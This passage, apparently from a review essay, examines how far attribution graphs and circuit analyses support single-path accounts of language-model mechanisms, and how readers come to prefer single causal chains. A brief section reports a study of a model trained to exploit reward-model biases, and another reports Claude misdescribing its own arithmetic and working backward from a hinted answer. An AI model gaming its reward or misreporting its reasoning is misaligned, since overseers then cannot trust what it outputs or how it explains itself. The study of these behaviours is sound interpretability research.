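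The difference arises because a probability cannot fall below zero. Removing the second subcomponent from the intact model lowers the probability by 0.304. After the first has been removed, the probability is only 0.158, and removing the second lowers it by 0.112. In log-odds, the two drops are nearly equal, at 1.32 from the intact model and 1.36 after the first removal.

The first subcomponent therefore accounts for 78% of the joint drop in probability but 58% of the joint drop in log-odds. Both figures are correct, so a path's share of an effect is meaningful only if the scale is specified. Log-odds usually suit an attribution graph better, because its edges into the output are contributions to logits.

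The two subcomponents' effects add up almost perfectly on one prompt, but that also doesn't show that the subcomponents work independently. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the earlier one feeds the MLP layer that contains the later one, so they work partly in series. A different prompt might give a different pattern.

### AND, OR and additive combinations

Parts of a model can combine in ways that no change of scale will turn into simple addition. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes three ways in which several sources can feed the same target:

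- In an AND combination, the target has its effect only if every source is active.
- In an OR combination, one active source is enough.
- In an additive combination, each source contributes separately, so the effect grows with the number of active sources.

Researchers can look for these by removing parts or by restoring them. To test by removal, they run the model on a normal prompt and replace one part's activity with its activity from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. To test by restoration, they run the altered prompt and put back one part's normal activity. Suppose two sources feed a target whose full effect is 1:

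| Combination | Change when one source is removed | Change when one source is restored |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one source reveals AND combinations, because the effect needs every source, but misses OR combinations, because the other source still produces the effect. Restoring one source reveals OR combinations but misses AND combinations. Both methods reveal additive combinations. Connections that only removal finds are therefore probably AND, those that only restoration finds are probably OR, and those that both find are probably additive.

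The researchers tested this classification on GPT-2 Small, using the task in which the model must choose between two names, such as Dylan and Ryan. Removing two connections they had labelled AND did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. OR combinations almost always joined parts with the same function, while AND combinations usually joined parts with different functions.

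The method cannot identify some kinds of combination, such as one in which either source works alone but the two together cancel each other out. It can also mislabel additive connections if the removal and restoration searches keep very different numbers of connections. The scale matters too, since the two bracket subcomponents look additive in log-odds but not in probability.

The AND case, where an answer needs two paths, is the most misleading for a one-path account. Removing either path destroys the answer, so a researcher who tests only one may conclude that it is the whole mechanism. The Dallas prompt resembles this case, since inhibiting the features for either the place or "capital" changed the answer. In the OR case, where either path is enough, a researcher could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a path that the model uses, because the answer survives without it.

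### Self-repair

A removal test can also understate a path's contribution because other parts of the model may compensate for the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer's effect increased, and MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

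*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to measure how much later parts of a model compensate for a removed component. Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, relative to the alternatives. If removing the head lowers this relative logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3. Someone who looked only at the final output would estimate the head's contribution at less than half of its direct effect.

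Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that compensate during self-repair are already at work in the undamaged model. Many researchers have instead pictured self-repair as a backup that switches on when the main route fails. The team asked four models from different families to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The team then varied the signal in these neurons gradually instead of only switching it off.

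They describe the strength of the signal by a dose, *λ*. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it would have for the opposite answer. For another unit *r* later in the model, the contribution to the correct verdict followed a nearly straight line:

*E*<sub>r</sub>(*λ*) = own<sub>r</sub> + *γ*<sub>r</sub> *λ*

The term own<sub>r</sub> is the unit's contribution when the core signal is absent, and *γ*<sub>r</sub> measures how the unit responds to that signal. If *γ*<sub>r</sub> is negative, the unit is a counterweight to the core neurons. Suppose own<sub>r</sub> is 0.5 and *γ*<sub>r</sub> is −1.5. In the normal model the unit contributes −1, against the correct answer. With the core signal removed it contributes 0.5, and with the signal reversed it contributes 2. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases,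 even though it seems to compensate when the signal is removed or reversed.

Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of the 81 later units they tested, whereas a backup that responded only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Of these, 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues chose units with an obvious connection to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not apply to the rest of the model. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that could respond showed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

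An ablation can therefore understate how much a path contributes. If other parts of the model normally counteract the path, removing it also removes their opposition, so the output changes less than the path's own contribution would suggest. A one-path account of the intact model would then be inaccurate because it leaves out the opposition.

Common ablation methods, such as setting a neuron to zero or to its average value, also deliver a different dose on each prompt, because the amount of signal they remove depends on the neuron's normal activity there. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and no longer follows a straight line. Steering with large negative factors may cause a similar problem, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test transcoder features.

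### Scores that change with the ablation method

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers disable, or ablate, the rest of the model. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

How researchers remove activity can also change which circuit they find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC, a program that removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. On the name task in GPT-2, using the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of 353 connections when it replaced removed activity with activity from another prompt, and 2,195 when it set removed activity to zero. The larger circuits were slightly less accurate, at 87.5% versus 90.75%.

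The result also depends on what counts as "the rest of the model." *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two common ways of running a circuit. The first keeps only the connections that the search selected, while the second keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. The second raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, largely because it let in connections outside the proposed circuit. A one-path account would be especially easy to overrate this way, because keeping every outgoing connection from its steps would restore many other paths.

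Scores for a single prompt are especially hard to interpret. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that they can rise and fall repeatedly as a circuit grows, and that an extremely poor score does not necessarily mean the circuit behaves very differently from the model. This is partly because the scores are ratios. If the full model and the fully ablated model differ by only 0.1 logits, a circuit that differs from the full model by 0.2 logits has an error of 200%. This matters for attribution graphs because each one describes a single prompt.

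### When several circuits fit equally well

Even a perfect score does not guarantee that a circuit is the only good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then combine the results.

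They found 85 circuits in this one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logical steps. They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total, even though the test required the network to respond correctly when the researchers altered its intermediate values.

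The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ greatly from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also consider the practical reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. This is a fair defence of using a one-path account for steering, but it does not support the claim that the path is *the* mechanism.

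Chen and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could perform the name task on its own, then searched for another while penalising any overlap with the first. Both circuits chose the correct name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the distinct connections in the two circuits. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

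Each of these two circuits also seemed necessary, because the model did no better than guessing when the researchers removed either one. This is strange because removing the first circuit leaves nearly all of the second in place, and the second works perfectly alone. Either the 96 shared connections are critical or the other active connections interfere with the second circuit. In both cases, each circuit passed the tests for sufficiency and necessity without being the only explanation.

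The smallest circuit was a single path of three connections, from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head in a late layer, then to the output. With everything else off, this circuit chose the correct name 86.7% of the time. With the full model running, removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Removing one connection already breaks the path, so the broken path cannot explain why accuracy falls so far when a second is removed. The connections must also be important to other paths.

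### Different circuits or different views of one?

Finding many circuits does not prove that a model has many mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked five Pythia models to copy either common or rare tokens from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for each group of tokens looked different, but connections found for one group generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the circuit search was picking different versions of the same computation.

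They also trained small models to follow two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt, and their tests correctly detected that the models used different components for each rule. This makes it less likely that the tests would miss a large difference. But the study examined only connections between whole components, so the models could still treat common and rare tokens differently at the level of features.

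*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found with different but defensible choices, including the ablation method, score, prompt wording and random seed. The circuits' functions agreed no more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.0146, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, so the searches were finding something real.

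These results may be compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the input, while *Explanation Multiplicity* changed the analysis and covered only one model and one task. Better measurements alone may not make circuits stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits were unstable partly because a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt, even when measured exactly. The study leaves open whether a stable core would emerge if the strongest connections counted for more.

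An attribution graph avoids part of this problem, because calculating it for a given transcoder and prompt always gives the same edges. The uncertainty returns when someone trains a different transcoder or picks one chain from the graph.

### Which test supports which claim?

The tests can be matched to the four levels of claim, from the existence of a path to its being the mechanism:

| Level | Suitable test | What the result depends on |
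|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Inhibit an early step and check that the later steps and the output respond as predicted | Whether the effect reaches beyond the next feature |
| 2. Share | Calculate the path's strength in the full graph, then block that path at its normal strength in the original model | The total, the scale and any self-repair |
| 3. Sufficiency | Keep the path and disable everything else, using several ablation methods | Which connections stay on and how the others are disabled |
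| 4. Mechanism | Remove the path alone and together with its rivals, restore each one separately, and search for other circuits that work | How thorough the search for rivals was |

The test that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" supports level 1 but not level 3, because the rest of the model was still running.

Most published steering tests of attribution graphs also support level 1. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams were sufficient, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise a maths problem.

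"Princess, so female, so her" has better support than most one-path accounts, but it falls short of level 3. Ablating its last step changed the answer to "his", which supports level 1. The sufficiency test also kept the verb pathway, so it did not show that the princess pathway alone could produce "her". Even together, the two pathways failed when the adversary chose which other parts of the model to leave on.

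## What is lost between the pruned graph and the published sentence?

Most readers see only a diagram with a handful of boxes, a paragraph about the diagram, or someone else's summary of that paragraph, rather than the pruned graph itself. Parallel paths often survive pruning but drop out later, as researchers group features into supernodes, decide which groups to draw, choose which prompts to publish, and describe the result in words. Much of this happens before the research team shares its finding.

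### Grouping features by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes, a process they call "inherently somewhat subjective". How they group features depends on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed to illustrate their claims.

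In their diagram for the Michael Jordan prompt, the box for his name combines features sensitive to "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings. One of the features with unrelated meanings is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The researchers think that a complex set of mechanisms brings information about him together at his surname, but the diagram doesn't show these mechanisms because they are all inside the box.

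To draw an arrow from a source supernode *S* to a target supernode *T*, they combine the normalised weights of the edges between their features:

*A*<sub>TS</sub> = Σ<sub>t∈T</sub> (*f*<sub>t</sub> × Σ<sub>s∈S</sub> *A*<sub>ts</sub>) / Σ<sub>t∈T</sub> *f*<sub>t</sub>

The inner sum is the share of one target feature's input that comes from the whole source group. The formula averages these shares over the target features, weighting each feature by *f*<sub>t</sub>, the fraction of its input that comes from outside its own supernode. A feature that mostly repeats a signal from its own group therefore gets little weight.

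Suppose a "Texas" supernode has two features. The first gets 90% of its input from the second and 10% from Dallas. The second gets 10% from the first, 60% from Dallas and 30% from elsewhere. A plain average would give the arrow from Dallas a weight of 0.35, but the formula gives (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60) / (0.10 + 0.90) = 0.55. This is reasonable if the group works as one step, because the arrow should describe how the signal enters the group.

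Grouping can also make many weak paths look like one strong path. In the invented Dallas graph, the chain through Texas and "say Austin" carries 12% of the influence on the output. Suppose the Dallas box contains six features, the Texas box five and the "say Austin" box four, and that every feature supplies 0.10 of the input to each feature in the next box or to the output. The three arrows then have weights of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, so the chain still carries 12%. But these arrows replace 54 edges that form 120 paths, each carrying only 0.1% of the influence. The diagram gives the right total for the group, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model relies on one strong path.

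Grouping features can make a diagram show a chain that no individual path follows. Imagine two Texas features with no edges between them. One receives 0.60 of its input from Dallas but sends nothing to "say Austin". The other receives nothing from Dallas but supplies half of the input to "say Austin". After grouping, the arrow into Texas has a weight of 0.30 and the arrow out has a weight of 0.50. Multiplying these weights gives a path strength of 0.15 from Dallas to "say Austin", but the true strength is zero. Researchers can avoid this mistake by calculating the strength of each path between individual features before adding up the paths for the group.

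### Deciding what to draw

Researchers also leave whole groups out of their diagrams. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues omitted a direct path from the token "B" and another through features that promote saying "B". In their study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in three languages, Lindsey and colleagues left a "predict size" group out of the simpler version of the French diagram because its effect was weaker.

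Ameisen and colleagues also leave out features that are necessary but "boring", which is why they did not measure whether their diagrams were sufficient. In an addition problem, for example, many features only make the model more likely to answer with a number. Without them the answer might not be a number, but they don't explain why it is 95. The researchers say future work should find more principled ways to pick out the interesting parts of a graph and to measure how much information is lost. One idea is to compare related prompts and ignore the features active on all of them.

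For one diagram, other researchers have since supplied some numbers. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, scored a human-made diagram of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B and compared it with a larger one that their program made. An earlier account of their method, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* (2025), gives scores for a pruned graph of the same prompt. In the two diagrams, any feature that the diagram leaves out counts as error:

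| Version of the Dallas graph | Features included | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned graph, from the earlier account | All that survived pruning | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Diagram made by the program | 458 in eight supernodes | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Diagram made by hand | 21 in five supernodes | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The replacement score of 0.30 means that all the routes from the prompt to the output in the hand-made diagram together carry 30% of the influence, so the chain through Texas, as drawn there, carries at most 30%.

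Yet the 21 features were almost as useful for steering as the 458. Birardi and Paulo asked the model about the capitals of the other 49 states and tried to redirect each answer to Austin by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features from the Dallas graph. They succeeded for 38 states with the hand-made groups and 40 with the automatic ones. Randomly chosen features never worked, and the features with the most influence worked for at most six states. The labeled features in the hand-made diagram can therefore control the answer, even though the diagram accounts for less than a third of the influence on it.

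A path can also be weak even though it makes a good story. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". One path in the graph fits the natural explanation, that the model recognised which answer the reward model would favour and gave it, but the researchers describe this path as quite weak. Stronger paths came from features that are active in ordinary recipes, such as those for herbs, and did not depend on the bias features. Even so, steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An account of only the bias path would therefore pass this steering test but omit the stronger paths.

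### Automated annotation

Grouping one graph's features by hand takes about one to two hours, so several teams have tried to automate it. An automatic method applies the same rules to every graph, which gives researchers less freedom to group features to suit a particular story, although the method's designers still decide what counts as a good group.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. They tested this on 100 questions with an intermediate step, half involving a US state and half a country. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the remaining graphs it missed features for that step, and in one the pruned graph contained no such features.

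This is strong evidence that features for the intermediate step are usually present, but it doesn't show how much of the answer depends on them. Patel and colleagues cut each graph to its 40 to 80 most influential nodes, which removes many weaker routes. The program also groups features without using the edges between them, so a "Texas" supernode could lie on a strong path or a weak one. Switching off the supernodes for the intermediate step lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it. This happened both on questions the model had answered correctly and on questions it had got wrong, so finding the step doesn't show that the model completed the chain.

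The program also simplifies the graph by instructing the language model to avoid groups for punctuation and common words. A final pass then merges similar supernodes and drops those judged irrelevant. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, this pass reduced the average number of supernodes from 11.1 to 8.3. In a test, the descriptions of the automatic supernodes matched the features in their groups better than those of the human ones did. But a group with an accurate description can still have little effect on the output. On arithmetic problems, where parallel paths are especially important, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the known structure.

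*ADAG*, the system by Arora and colleagues, measures which words in the prompt activate each neuron and which possible outputs the neuron promotes or suppresses, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. This helps it avoid grouping a neuron that promotes "Austin" with one that suppresses it. Almost no pairs of neurons within *ADAG*'s groups had opposite effects on the outputs, compared with between 10% and 23% of pairs with standard clustering methods.

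The boundaries between groups are still blurry. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons into 64 clusters, a number they chose by hand, and the clusters had a silhouette score of 0.19, where 1 means clearly separate and near 0 means overlapping. The main diagram of the Dallas prompt shows only the 50 strongest edges between clusters and hides any cluster left without an edge, although the complete diagram is in an appendix.

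Arora and colleagues also switched off each cluster in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most clusters had little effect alone, but a few stood out:

| Cluster switched off | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin | 52.7% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas | 93.4% |
| A cluster that suppresses southern capitals | Austin | 98.4% |

*ADAG* put the first two steps of "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" into a single cluster. Switching it off had a large effect, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%, but "Austin" was still the most likely answer. The cluster for capital cities, which the usual sentence leaves out, had a greater effect. This does not prove that the route through Texas is weaker, because other clusters may also contain information about Texas.

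Birardi and Paulo's program, which made the diagram with 458 features, tests how features behave on different prompts. For each graph, a language model writes a few short test sentences, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The program records which word in each sentence activates a feature most, then uses fixed rules to give the feature a role and a name, so anyone who disagrees with a label can see which rule produced it. For example, the program named one feature "Say (capital)" because in the test sentences it was active on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital". The Dallas prompt alone might suggest that this feature detects "is", since that was the word it was most active on there.

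The replacement and completeness scores of these diagrams are of little help in judging whether the grouping is right. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* points out that the scores are nearly the same however someone groups a given set of features, because they depend mainly on which features the diagram includes. Across five prompts, the average replacement score fell from 0.70 for the pruned graph to 0.54 for the grouped diagram, and the average completeness score fell from 0.90 to 0.83. These drops measure what the program left out, not whether it combined routes that it should have kept apart.

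The steering tests are better evidence for the labels. Across all 2,450 pairs of states, Birardi and Paulo redirected the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features. But they counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations of groups worked, and searched for a suitable steering strength when the default failed. The success rate also fell to 41.7% for questions about company founders and 18.9% for those about painters. The results support the claim that the groups can affect the answer, but do not measure how much each group normally contributes.

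### Choosing which graphs to publish

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present only successful cases, which they say are undoubtedly a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can reveal. Even in those cases, they believe they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

This kind of selection probably favours clean chains, because a graph with a few strong, clearly labelled steps is easier to understand than one that spreads the effect over hundreds of weak features or error nodes. The bias could be large. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 out of 100 prompts have one dominant path. If researchers can make sense of 80% of those and 10% of the rest, they will understand 24 prompts, 16 of which have a dominant path. Their success rate would be about a quarter, as it was for Lindsey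 and colleagues, but two-thirds of their published examples would have a dominant path, compared with a fifth of all prompts.

Nobody has measured how large this bias is in real attribution graphs. Many published cases, such as addition, also have several paths. Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception" and that almost every prompt they investigated had several. If even the easiest graphs to understand have parallel paths, the ones researchers set aside are unlikely to be simpler.

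The researchers chose their feature labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a diagram to fit the results. However, they did not formally preregister their hypotheses. They published interactive versions of the graphs, which let readers look for paths that the diagrams leave out.

Automation can make selection more severe by letting researchers search many graphs with little effort. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out snippets that were likely to produce dull predictions. A language model then rated how interesting each graph was, based partly on whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept. The researchers used these ratings to choose ten graphs for people to review, and presented two.

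In one of these, Gemma-2-2B was given "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" and continued with "Fork". The graph contained several groups of features for rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". In the other graph, the model had to name an Academy Award category, and separate supernodes promoted animation, documentaries and other kinds of film in parallel. An automated search can therefore find parallel paths. But two graphs chosen from 1,000 for being interesting cannot show how often a model has a hidden intermediate step or how often one path dominates.

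### From the paper to the retelling

For the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues report shortcuts as well as the two-step path. They also report a feature that makes "Austin" less likely when it is the expected next word, perhaps to regulate the model's confidence. *Circuit Tracing*, which the same team released on the same day, omits both when it summarises the result in one line as the model "going Dallas → Texas → Austin". Its next sentence makes a more precise claim, that the researchers can see and manipulate the Texas step.

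The later retellings by Arora and colleagues, Anthropic and VentureBeat also leave out the shortcuts, as does a summary by Patel and colleagues. The researchers had already simplified the account in their own summaries, so the journalists did not have to.

Omitting a single word can also make the method sound more complete. Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs let them "partially trace the chain of intermediate steps" behind a response. The software developer Simon Willison quoted this phrase in a post on 27 March 2025, the day Anthropic published the research, but began the quotation after "partially". Both versions call the steps a "chain", so readers of either might expect a single sequence.

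Willison writes that the same prompt in three languages uses "similar circuits", which closely matches the paper. But the paper also reports that, of the 27 features in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts and only 10 appeared in the pruned graphs for all three. The same general account can therefore describe three graphs that depend on partly different features.

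The rhyming result changed more as people repeated it. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Before it began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and they influenced the words that followed. The Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, has a copy of Anthropic's public post. In a summary on that page, apparently written by a reader, Claude decides on the final word and then works out a sentence that leads to it.

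The published sentence captures the most surprising part of the finding but leaves out competing groups of features in the full graph, which promoted parts of the rhyme, such as an "ab" sound. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model does not always plan. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This evidence supports "Claude can plan a rhyme in advance" better than a claim about what Claude does whenever it writes a poem.

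The same summary describes Claude choosing the answer to a calculation and then finding steps that lead to it. In the study, this happened when a person had given the model a hint about the answer. The study also includes cases where the model performed the steps it wrote down.

In their own summary of the earlier addition result, Lindsey and colleagues keep the parallel paths. These paths are the main point of the finding, so even a short summary has to include them. The main point of the Dallas example is the intermediate step, which a summary can convey without mentioning the other routes.

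Claude explained its own addition as a single path. When the researchers asked how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its original answer showed the same parallel features as before, not this sequence. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

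## Why do people prefer a single causal chain?

In many experiments, people choose an explanation with one cause over an explanation with two, even when the two-cause explanation is more likely. This preference could help explain why people keep "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" each time they retell the story but leave out the other routes. But in most of these experiments, people diagnose imaginary diseases, and in some other settings people prefer explanations with more causes. No published study appears to have tested how readers of attribution graphs, or of similar diagrams with weighted arrows, decide what to report, so the connection to one-path accounts is an inference.

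### One disease or two?

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked university students to imagine they were doctors on an alien planet, treating a patient with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases each caused one. When students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

Choosing the single disease may be sensible. If each disease independently affects 10% of aliens, only 1% have both of the other two. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease, using numbers that sometimes made the pair more likely than the single disease. In a further experiment, 108 students saw groups of healthy and sick aliens on a screen instead of reading the numbers.

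| Likelihood of the single disease, compared with the pair | Expected to choose the single disease | Chose it after reading numbers | Chose it after seeing aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Nearly as likely (9 to 10) | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| Half as likely | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as likely | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The expected figures, calculated here, assume that people choose each explanation as often as it would be true. The students did respond to the evidence, but they started with a preference for one disease. Lombrozo estimates that those who read numbers treated the single disease as about four times more likely than it was:

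perceived odds ≈ 4 × actual odds

When the single disease was half as likely as the pair, a preference equivalent to a factor of 4 shifts the odds of choosing it from 1:2 to 2:1. This predicts that two-thirds of students would choose the single disease, as they did. The preference was weaker among those who saw the aliens, equivalent to a factor of about 2.

Students who chose the single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was. About 7% of the aliens on the screen had it. When the pair was twice as likely, students who chose the single disease estimated 19% on average, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The first group did not overestimate the other diseases.

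The preference for a single cause mostly disappeared when Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both diseases. Only 17% of them then chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the same figure. Readers of attribution graphs are more like the second group. The graphs show the weight of each edge but not each path's share of the output, so readers have to multiply and add many weights to find out how much a chain leaves out. If Lombrozo's result carries over, stating a path's share would weaken the appeal of a single chain more than listing every edge weight.

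Giving people the relevant probabilities may not entirely remove their preference for simpler explanations. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, told 233 people how common each explanation was and how likely it was to produce the symptoms. On a 100-point scale, people still rated the simpler explanation about 13 points more probable than these figures could account for, and about 24 points more satisfying. In an earlier study where people estimated the figures themselves, the effect on probability was about twice as large, but the effect on satisfaction was similar. Better information may therefore correct a reader's beliefs about a single causal chain without making a fuller account more satisfying.

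### Which causes do people count?

An explanation can be simple because it has few causes in total or because it has few unexplained causes, meaning causes that nothing else in the explanation accounts for. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), separated the two by letting one alien disease cause another:

| Fuller explanation | Alternative | Total causes | Unexplained causes | Chose the fuller explanation |
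|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummel's disease caused Tritchet's disease, which caused the symptoms | Tritchet's disease arose on its own | 2 or 1 | 1 or 1 | 44% |
| Hummel's disease caused both Tritchet's and Morad's disease, which together caused the symptoms | Tritchet's and Morad's disease arose separately | 3 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 83% |

Participants had no clear preference between a long and a short chain, but they strongly preferred three diseases with one origin to two diseases with separate origins. People who wanted as few causes as possible would have chosen the short chain and the two diseases. This experiment had only 36 participants after exclusions, but a larger one with 291 found the same pattern. Participants first saw 120 aliens, which showed how often the diseases occurred together. Their choices between the long and short chains followed these frequencies. When the explanations differed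 in their number of unexplained causes, participants behaved as if the one with a single origin had started with a 69% chance of being true.

Pacer and Lombrozo also tested whether choosing an explanation changes what people remember. They asked 168 participants to estimate how often they had seen each combination of diseases, either before or after explaining a patient's symptoms. When the evidence did not favour the explanation with one origin, participants who chose it remembered the evidence as favouring it more than it did. This distortion was larger among those who explained first, so committing to the explanation must have caused part of it. A researcher who settles on a chain early might also remember it as stronger than it was, although a researcher can return to the graph, while these participants could not look at the cases again.

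These experiments excluded about half of their recruits for failing reading checks, which makes it harder to generalise from them, but the results were similar with looser checks. Very few participants mentioned simplicity when they justified their choices, so if researchers have the same preference, they may not notice it.

### What this suggests about graphs

In an attribution graph, the unexplained causes are the points where paths start. "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" has one starting point, and more steps between Dallas and Austin would not add another. If Pacer and Lombrozo's results apply here, readers should like a long chain from one source as much as a short one.

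Readers are likely to drop error nodes first, because these nodes have no inputs and are literally unexplained causes. In the invented Dallas graph, errors enter at Texas, at "say Austin" and at the output. These errors carry 28% of the influence and the chain carries only 12%, but mentioning all three would raise the number of unexplained causes from one to four. Readers are likely to drop scattered weak features for a similar reason. These features do have inputs, but a reader who never traces them is left with ten causes that seem unexplained.

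A preference for few unexplained causes does not explain why people leave out the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The shortcut starts at the same word as the longer path, so including it would add no unexplained cause. Participants readily accepted an explanation in which one disease led to the symptoms by two branches. The preference predicts accounts with a single source, but those accounts could still contain several paths.

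The total number of steps may also matter more in a graph than it did in these experiments. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that when people must consider very many possible causes, limited memory could lead them to prefer explanations with fewer causes overall. Their participants had at most three diseases to consider, while a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes.

### Why people overlook the other routes

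People may also prefer a single chain because they don't think about other causes when they reason forward from one. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010) tested this in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*. They asked mental health practitioners how likely a patient with depression was to be lethargic, then asked again with all other causes of lethargy ruled out. The second answer should be lower, because other causes can only make lethargy more likely. A separate group reasoned from lethargy to depression, where ruling out other causes should raise the answer.

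| Participants | Predicting the effect, other causes possible | Predicting the effect, other causes ruled out | Diagnosing the cause, other causes possible | Diagnosing the cause, other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 practitioners (scale of 1 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 75 students, on actions and goals (0 to 100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| 63 students, on conditions that pass from one thing to another (0 to 100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

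Both the practitioners and the students took other causes into account when they diagnosed but not when they predicted. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people predict by imagining how a cause would produce its effect, and that they usually imagine only one or a few mechanisms.

"Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" runs forwards, like a prediction, so a reader who follows it may never ask what else contributed to "Austin". This could explain why the shortcut is missing. Researchers compute the graph backwards from the output, which is closer to diagnosis, so they may be more aware of other routes than their readers.

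However, working backwards does not reliably fix this. When Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) let people search for information in a diagnostic problem, most did not look for information about the alternative unless prompted. Reasoning from the output may help only if pruning and diagram drawing have left the other routes visible.

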